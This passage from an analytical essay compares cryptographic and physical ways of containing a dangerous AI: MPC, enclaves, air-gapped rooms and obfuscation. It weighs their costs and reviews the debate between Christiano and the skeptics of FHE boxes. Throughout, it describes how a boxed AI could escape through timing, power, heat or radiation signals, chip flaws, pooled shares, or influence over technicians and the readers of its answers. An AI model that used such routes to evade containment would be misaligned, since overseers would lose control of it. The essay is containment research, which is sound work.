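The operators of an MPC box have to trust that its machines never pool their shares. Everything needed to reconstruct the AI is online for the whole run, whereas the operators of an FHE box can lock the secret key away, or even destroy it if they give up on the answer. Anyone who controls two of the three machines in an MPC box can read what the AI is computing and, if the weights are shared too, copy the AI. The dealer in a two-party system is just as sensitive, since it has the masks that hide every value.

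Dong and colleagues suggest hosting the three machines with competing cloud companies, which they think are unlikely to collude. That may be enough for a customer's private documents. Operators of a box for a dangerous AI would also have to consider a government that can give orders to all three companies, or a flaw in software that all three use.

More machines make collusion harder. With five machines and a random parabola in place of the line, any two can pool their shares and still learn nothing. But in *Federated Inference* (2026), a small neural network took 72 milliseconds with two parties and 268 with five, not counting network delay. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with up to 63 parties, though none on language models.

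Most of these systems also assume that every machine follows the protocol. The boxed AI can't make a machine break it, but an intruder could. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-party system that stays secure if one machine breaks the protocol, and that runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as systems without this protection. The system in *SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also protects against cheating. Its number of rounds of communication doesn't grow with the size of the computation, so long distances between machines slow it much less.

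The fast systems give up some of what attracted Terrisse to MPC. They use pseudorandom generators to produce keys and masks, so they are secure only if some computational problem is hard to solve, though this is a weaker assumption than FHE requires.

A capable program inside an MPC box cannot affect any single machine in a way that depends on what it is computing. The weak points are places where traces from two machines combine, such as a shared power supply or a monitoring system that collects data from every site. As with FHE, the program also influences the people who read its approved answer.

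### Secure chips and locked rooms

An enclave is a protected area of a computer where the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted, so that other software and the machine's owner can't read it. The processor decrypts the data to work on it, so the arithmetic runs at nearly full speed. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports overheads of 3.1 to 13.1% for models of 6 to 8 billion parameters in processor enclaves. In *SpliTEE* (2026), running a model entirely in such an enclave was 14 times slower than using an unprotected GPU, but a processor without an enclave was 13 times slower, so the enclave added only about 8% to the running time.

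Recent Nvidia GPUs also have a confidential mode. *EnclaveX* (2026) tests Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 in this mode and finds that its own software adds no overhead. Both sides of the comparison used confidential mode, so the result doesn't measure the overhead of the mode itself. That overhead is probably small when a model generates text, because little data crosses the encrypted link between processor and GPU.

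The low overhead of enclaves is of limited use for containment, because they protect a program from its surroundings, while a box has to protect the surroundings from the program. The AI runs unencrypted inside the chip. It can pause or vary its workload, which changes the chip's timing, power use and heat, and it may find flaws in the software or the chip. An enclave makes the weights harder to steal and lets a distant operator verify which program is running, so it would make a good second layer for each machine in an MPC box.

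Physical isolation means running the AI unencrypted on a computer without a network connection, in a shielded room with its own power supply. The overhead h is 1. Operators also have to pay for the building, but they can spread that cost over many runs. Padding adds almost no computation, because the computer can sit idle once the AI has finished, and operators can leave the answer in the room until a date fixed in advance.

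An isolated AI has full control of whatever its own computer can do. Security researchers have used side effects of ordinary operation to send data out of disconnected computers, including some inside metal cages that block radio waves. An AI might find other side effects that nobody has thought to block. It could also influence the technicians who repair the machine and the computer that reads its output. Isolation requires by far the fewest resources of any option, but its protection depends on the builders having anticipated every way out.

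### Obfuscation

Indistinguishability obfuscation would do more than FHE but require much more computation. It scrambles a program so that anyone can run it and read the output. If two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell which of them a scrambled program came from. Operators could scramble the AI and its verifier together as one program that outputs only approved answers. Nobody would need to hold a key during the run or decrypt anything afterwards.

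Known constructions are so slow that nobody has used them on a program anywhere near the size of a language model. Anyone with a copy could also rerun the program on new inputs and collect an approved answer each time, so the operators would lose control over how much information gets out. The usual constructions work on circuits, which need the same step budget as FHE.

The table compares all five kinds of box. The values of h are for one user, and those for FHE and MPC come from models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

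| Box | Overhead h | Padding needed | Main assumptions | What the box does not stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FHE | About 40,000 with readable weights, perhaps 80,000 to 1 million with encrypted ones | Full step budget, or checkpoints with a key holder | Lattice problems stay hard and the key stays secret | Influence through the approved answer and the stopping time |
| MPC on nearby machines | About 2,000 with readable weights, 7,000 with shared ones | Full step budget, or checkpoints without a key holder | No two machines pool their shares | The same, plus leaks where traces of two machines meet |
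| Enclave | About 1.1 on processors, probably similar on GPUs | Idle waiting, which anyone measuring the chip can detect | The chip and its maker's keys are sound | Signals through timing, power and heat, and attacks on the chip or its software |
| Physical isolation | 1, plus the building | Idle waiting until a fixed date | The builders blocked every channel and the staff are careful | Anything the AI can do with its own computer, including signals nobody foresaw |
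| Obfuscation | Unknown, far above FHE | Full step budget | Newer and less tested than those of FHE | Influence through every approved answer, on as many runs as anyone likes |

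## How proponents and skeptics judge the cost

People judged the cost of cryptographic boxes long before anyone could measure it. Christiano gave his estimates in 2010, when FHE was about a year old. The most detailed skeptical post, *FHE can't save us*, dates from August 2024, two years before Kanpak and Unat published their encrypted text generator. The post's range for the overhead holds up well, but several of its supporting arguments don't. Most of the disagreement is about what the box is for and which alternatives it should be compared with.

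### Christiano's three guesses

In the comments on *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Christiano gave three very different figures for the slowdown, each assuming a different kind of technology.

He estimated that the cryptography of the day, with dedicated hardware, would slow a computation by a factor of about 2 billion, the figure used earlier to time encrypted proof checks. This assumed about 300 encrypted operations per processor instruction. He correctly called the estimate optimistic. On a processor that executes 3 billion instructions a second, a slowdown of 2 billion makes each instruction take two-thirds of a second. Even if all 300 operations ran at once, each would have to finish within that time. An implementation described in 2012 needed 30 minutes for a single bootstrap, about 2,700 times as long.

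He also said he would not be surprised by a 100-fold slowdown if smart people worked on the problem. He was guessing about a future method designed for boxing, since he considered FHE more powerful than boxing required. The closest method anyone has built is MPC, with an h of about 2,000 for a language model on nearby machines.

His most hopeful figure was a program running 10 times slower on 20 times as many processors. It applied to languages such as Lisp, which suit parallel computation, and it assumed that cryptographers would find "constant rate" encryption, in which ciphertexts are larger than the data by only a fixed factor. The definition of h counts every processor, so this is

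h = 10 × 20 = 200.

None of his three figures includes padding. If padding doubles the computation (p = 2), even his best case requires 400 times as much computation as running in plaintext. Today's working value of 40,000 is 200 times his best case and 1/50,000 of his figure for 2010, but he was thinking of ordinary programs, which are much harder to encrypt efficiently than language models.

### His later view

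Christiano later wrote that the cryptography in his post was fine, but that he no longer endorsed the idea or considered it interesting. He was answering the reader who had brought up Meltdown and Spectre, which became public in January 2018, so he wrote this at least seven years after the post. He gave no reasons, but added that indistinguishability obfuscation would now be the more natural tool, though "even less competitive".

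In *AMA*, an April 2021 question-and-answer session, Christiano mentioned an early post he had written mainly to amuse readers of the forum LessWrong, where it appeared. He said it was a side-observation from his work in theoretical computer science and that he was not proud of it. He was almost certainly referring to the 2010 post, whose page lists a comment from that session among its citations.

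He explained his doubts about this kind of box in another thread, *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, about a proposed prize for making FHE practical. He doesn't expect attacks through heat or radiation by an extremely sophisticated AI to be an important part of the problem. He expects that, long before an AI used in such a limited way could transform the world, developers will deploy AI widely, or use it inside their own companies, in ways that let it cause a lot of trouble. He also thinks the overhead is very unlikely to be acceptable, and that even a factor of 10 is "pushing it a whole lot". He would prefer ordinary protections against leaks, at a tiny fraction of the cost, and caution about how people use an AI's outputs and how far they let it pursue plans they can't understand.

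Faster chips would address only part of his objection. His point about wide deployment would stand even if encryption added no overhead, because a box can't prevent harm from the AIs that people run outside it.

Vanessa Kosoy links to the post in *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), and davidad (David Dalrymple) links to it in *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). The links alone don't show that either researcher would accept the overhead of a boxed run.

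### The range and the formula in *FHE can't save us*

The skeptic mainly argues that FHE makes computation 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more expensive, which rules it out for containing a powerful AI. Measured overheads for language models mostly fall in this range. They are about 40,000 times for one user with readable weights, and perhaps 80,000 to 1 million times with encrypted weights. Compared with a company's batched requests, the overhead is about 6 million times, so the skeptic's upper limit is too low for some purposes.

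The evidence offered for the range is weaker. One example is that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about 9 seconds, compared with nanoseconds for unencrypted ones, but that is a factor of billions, far outside the range. The example also covers only one multiplication, whereas encrypted language models pack thousands of numbers into each ciphertext and multiply them all at once. In the skeptic's rough comparison using a small image-recognition network, the encrypted version took 1.8 seconds per image and the unencrypted version took 0.91 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, a factor of about 2,000. But a network that small needs far fewer sequential operations than a language model.

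The post also gives a formula for the running time of FHE,

O(λ⁴ × 2^L),

where λ is the security parameter, typically about 128, and L is the circuit depth, the number of operations that have to happen one after another. If this were right, every extra layer of operations would double the cost, and no language model could ever run under encryption.

The toy scheme from the first section shows where such a formula could come from. Its noise starts at 5. Multiplying two ciphertexts raises it to 25, multiplying two of the results raises it to 625, and the next layer raises it to 390,625. The number of digits roughly doubles at each layer, and the secret number has to be larger than the noise. Ten layers require a secret of more than 700 digits, and twenty require more than 700,000. Without a way to control the noise, the computation required therefore grows exponentially with depth.

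Bootstrapping removes this growth, because the secret only has to be big enough for the few layers between one refresh and the next. Each operation then has a roughly fixed cost, and

total cost ≈ number of operations × cost per operation, including its share of the bootstrapping.

The skeptic is wrong that the exponential formula already includes bootstrapping, as the time needed to generate a second token shows. The second token depends on the first, so generating both takes a circuit about twice as deep. Under the formula, doubling the depth from L to 2L multiplies the computation by 2^L. GPT-2 small has 12 layers. If each needed only ten multiplications in sequence, L would be 120 and the second token would multiply the computation by about 10^36, whereas in Kanpak and Unat's system a second token adds another nine minutes.

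This mistake does little to weaken the skeptic's conclusion, which depends on the overhead range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 and not on the formula. The formula also contradicts that range, because an overhead that doubles with every layer would exceed a million in any deep computation.

### Training a model or asking it one question

The skeptic has a different use in mind from Christiano's quarantine. A developer would encrypt the whole process of training, aligning and evaluating an AI, then decrypt the finished model if it passes the evaluation and delete it if it fails.

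Training a large model on encrypted data is out of reach at current overheads. The lowest measured h for processing many tokens at once is about 45,000, which would raise the cost of a $100 million training run to $4.5 trillion. A run that takes three months unencrypted would take about 11,000 years on the same number of machines. The actual overhead would be even higher, because that h was measured with readable weights, and a model trained on encrypted data has encrypted weights.

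A single question takes far less computation. Processing a token during training takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating one afterwards, because the machine also has to work out how to adjust each weight. Meta trained Llama-3-8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Compared with a boxed run of 328,000 tokens, the padded budget in the earlier example, training takes about

3 × 15 trillion / 328,000 ≈ 140 million

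times as much computation. A box can therefore be hopeless for training and still be affordable for some questions.

The skeptic's estimate leaves out padding. This is reasonable for training, because developers choose the number of training steps in advance, but it is a serious omission for a question put to a boxed AI. If padding multiplies the computation by a factor p between 2 and 10, an overhead of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times becomes 2,000 to 10 million times.

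There is still good reason to worry about training. In Christiano's story, someone brings the operators the design of an AI that nobody has run, but modern developers have no such design. By the time a language model can answer a hard question, it has already processed trillions of tokens on unencrypted machines, and it may have spent much of its training reasoning at length and running code. Operators who fear that an AI could send signals through heat or radiation have to explain why it didn't do so during training.

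Proponents might answer that the model became dangerous only late in training, or that it becomes dangerous only when it spends much longer on a question than it ever did in training. Either claim could be true, but it would be hard to establish. An operator who encrypts only the final question gets less protection than Christiano described in his original argument.

### Incentives and control of the keys

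The skeptic argues that developers build powerful AI in order to deploy it, so they have little reason to pay for something that restricts deployment. Even if the overhead fell to a factor of 10, which would take several breakthroughs, a developer would need ten times its present computing budget to train the same model in a box. Christiano was just as doubtful in 2010, when he told a reader that a quarantine would not hold for long if the boxed AI were doing productive work for society, because people would let it out without it having to say anything.

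This seems right for any AI that could earn money outside the box, but less convincing for one that its developer has already decided not to release, since that AI earns nothing either way. A participant in the bounty thread liked containment for political reasons, arguing that policymakers are comfortable with simple ideas like building a cage before handling the animal, and that spending money on containment doesn't put a company or country behind its rivals. The second point is true of research into boxes, but a developer who had to use one for its main products would fall behind immediately.

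The skeptic's other worry is that a successful box would concentrate power. Whoever holds the decryption key and runs the evaluation decides whether the world gets a superintelligent AI. The skeptic thinks this power may be about as dangerous as a misaligned AI. The proposed remedy is to divide the key among several parties, such as representatives of different countries, so that some minimum number of them must agree to decrypt anything. The parties would also run the computation jointly using MPC, which the skeptic estimates would multiply the cost by another factor of 100 or more.

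Dividing the key doesn't require that extra factor. If five institutions hold shares and any three can decrypt, they use their shares only to decrypt the verifier's bit and the approved answer. The encrypted run is unchanged and still happens on one machine that learns nothing about the data. Adding MPC to FHE would mostly hide information that FHE already hides. Terrisse's reply goes further, proposing that MPC replace FHE, which makes the box cheaper.

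Christiano's quarantine also gives its operators less power than the skeptic's scheme, which releases the whole model once it passes evaluation. Christiano's operators get one checked answer, although anyone who can use the key freely can also decrypt the AI.

### What the box has to beat

If the alternative is running the same AI without a box, Christiano's later standard is about right, and even h × p = 10 is hard to justify. Proponents usually compare the box with not running the AI at all, in which case the overhead only has to be low enough for the answer to be worth its cost and arrive in time. Terrisse is even more cautious. He doesn't think running a superintelligence is ever useful, but he wants any that is run to be boxed. One of Christiano's readers suggested that a friendly AI with vast resources could also use a box while designing its successor, since it wouldn't need to compete.

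Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a different doubt about the original use of the box, which was to have an unfriendly AI design a friendly one. He argued that this would be worthwhile only if people could build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it designed was friendly, but couldn't build a friendly one themselves. He thought this combination very unlikely. Christiano replied that people could very probably build a hostile AI first, and that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it would help to have a superintelligence write the proof. But he conceded that stating formally what friendliness means might be as hard as the original problem. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't apply to using a box to get a mathematical proof, because a program can check the proof without any theory of friendliness.

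Physical isolation is another option. A participant in the bounty thread pointed out that people could already build a shielded cage with one-way data links and completely reset the computer inside after each test. In 2010 another reader called the encryption pointless and recommended an ordinary sandbox that wipes its memory. Christiano answered that he wanted to rule out the objection that there is always something you haven't thought of.

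How much that assurance is worth depends on how dangerous the AI is. Take the ten-hour, $100 run from earlier, with h = 40,000 and p = 2. It would cost $8 million in an FHE box and, leaving aside the building, about $100 in a shielded room. Let e be the chance that the AI does harm from the room in some way that encryption would have prevented, and let D be the damage. Considering money alone, the box is the better choice if

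e × D > $8 million.

For damage of $1 trillion, e only has to be above 1 in 125,000. Someone who takes such attacks seriously could easily believe it is, while someone who shares Christiano's later view might put it much lower. The run would still take 91 years, so even an operator who accepts the price may have to reject the box because of the wait.

Greater possible damage doesn't always strengthen the case for boxing, because no box stops the AI from influencing people through its approved answer. If the possible damage is extreme and the AI has much freedom in choosing its answer, the operators' best option is not to run it. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) is therefore most attractive when the AI is too dangerous for a shielded room but the answer is short or unique, so reading it carries little risk.

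### How quickly the overhead might fall

The skeptic doesn't expect special chips to arrive in time. In an earlier version of the post, *The Pragmatic Side of Cryptographically Boxing AI*, he or she said that a clever breakthrough might reduce the overhead to between 1 and 10. The revised version gives a range of 10 to 100, and only with several breakthroughs in both algorithms and manufacturing. Both versions argue that encryption increases the amount of data by at least two orders of magnitude, whatever hardware processes it, though the skeptic claims no expertise in cryptography. That increase is hard to reconcile with an overhead of 10 or less, so the revised estimate is an improvement.

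Both versions also predict that the gap will widen as AI hardware improves, which is partly right. AI chips have gained much of their recent speed by using less precise numbers, while FHE needs exact arithmetic on large integers. But encrypted models now run on the same GPUs as ordinary ones, so many improvements help both.

The history is more encouraging than the skeptic suggests. A bootstrap took 30 minutes in the 2012 implementation and takes 18.8 milliseconds in the system of You and colleagues, almost 100,000 times faster. Much of this speedup comes from better hardware, which has made plaintext runs faster too, but a modern bootstrap also refreshes thousands of numbers at once.

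If h fell from Christiano's 2 billion in 2010 to 40,000 in 2026, it halved about once a year. At that rate, it would reach 100 in the mid-2030s and 10 about three years later. This is a crude forecast, because the starting point is a guess about a different kind of program and the growth in data may stop the trend before h reaches 10. Still, an operator who expects to need a box in 2027 and one who expects to need it in 2036 could reasonably disagree about whether FHE will be ready in time.

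Several people in the bounty thread thought a prize for faster FHE would make little difference, because its commercial uses already attract so much money and talent. That money should keep reducing h for the jobs customers pay for. Most customers want to hide their own data from a company whose model is unencrypted, and few need an encrypted model to generate hundreds of thousands of tokens. Progress on encrypted weights and very long runs, which matter most for a box, may therefore be slower than the overall trend.
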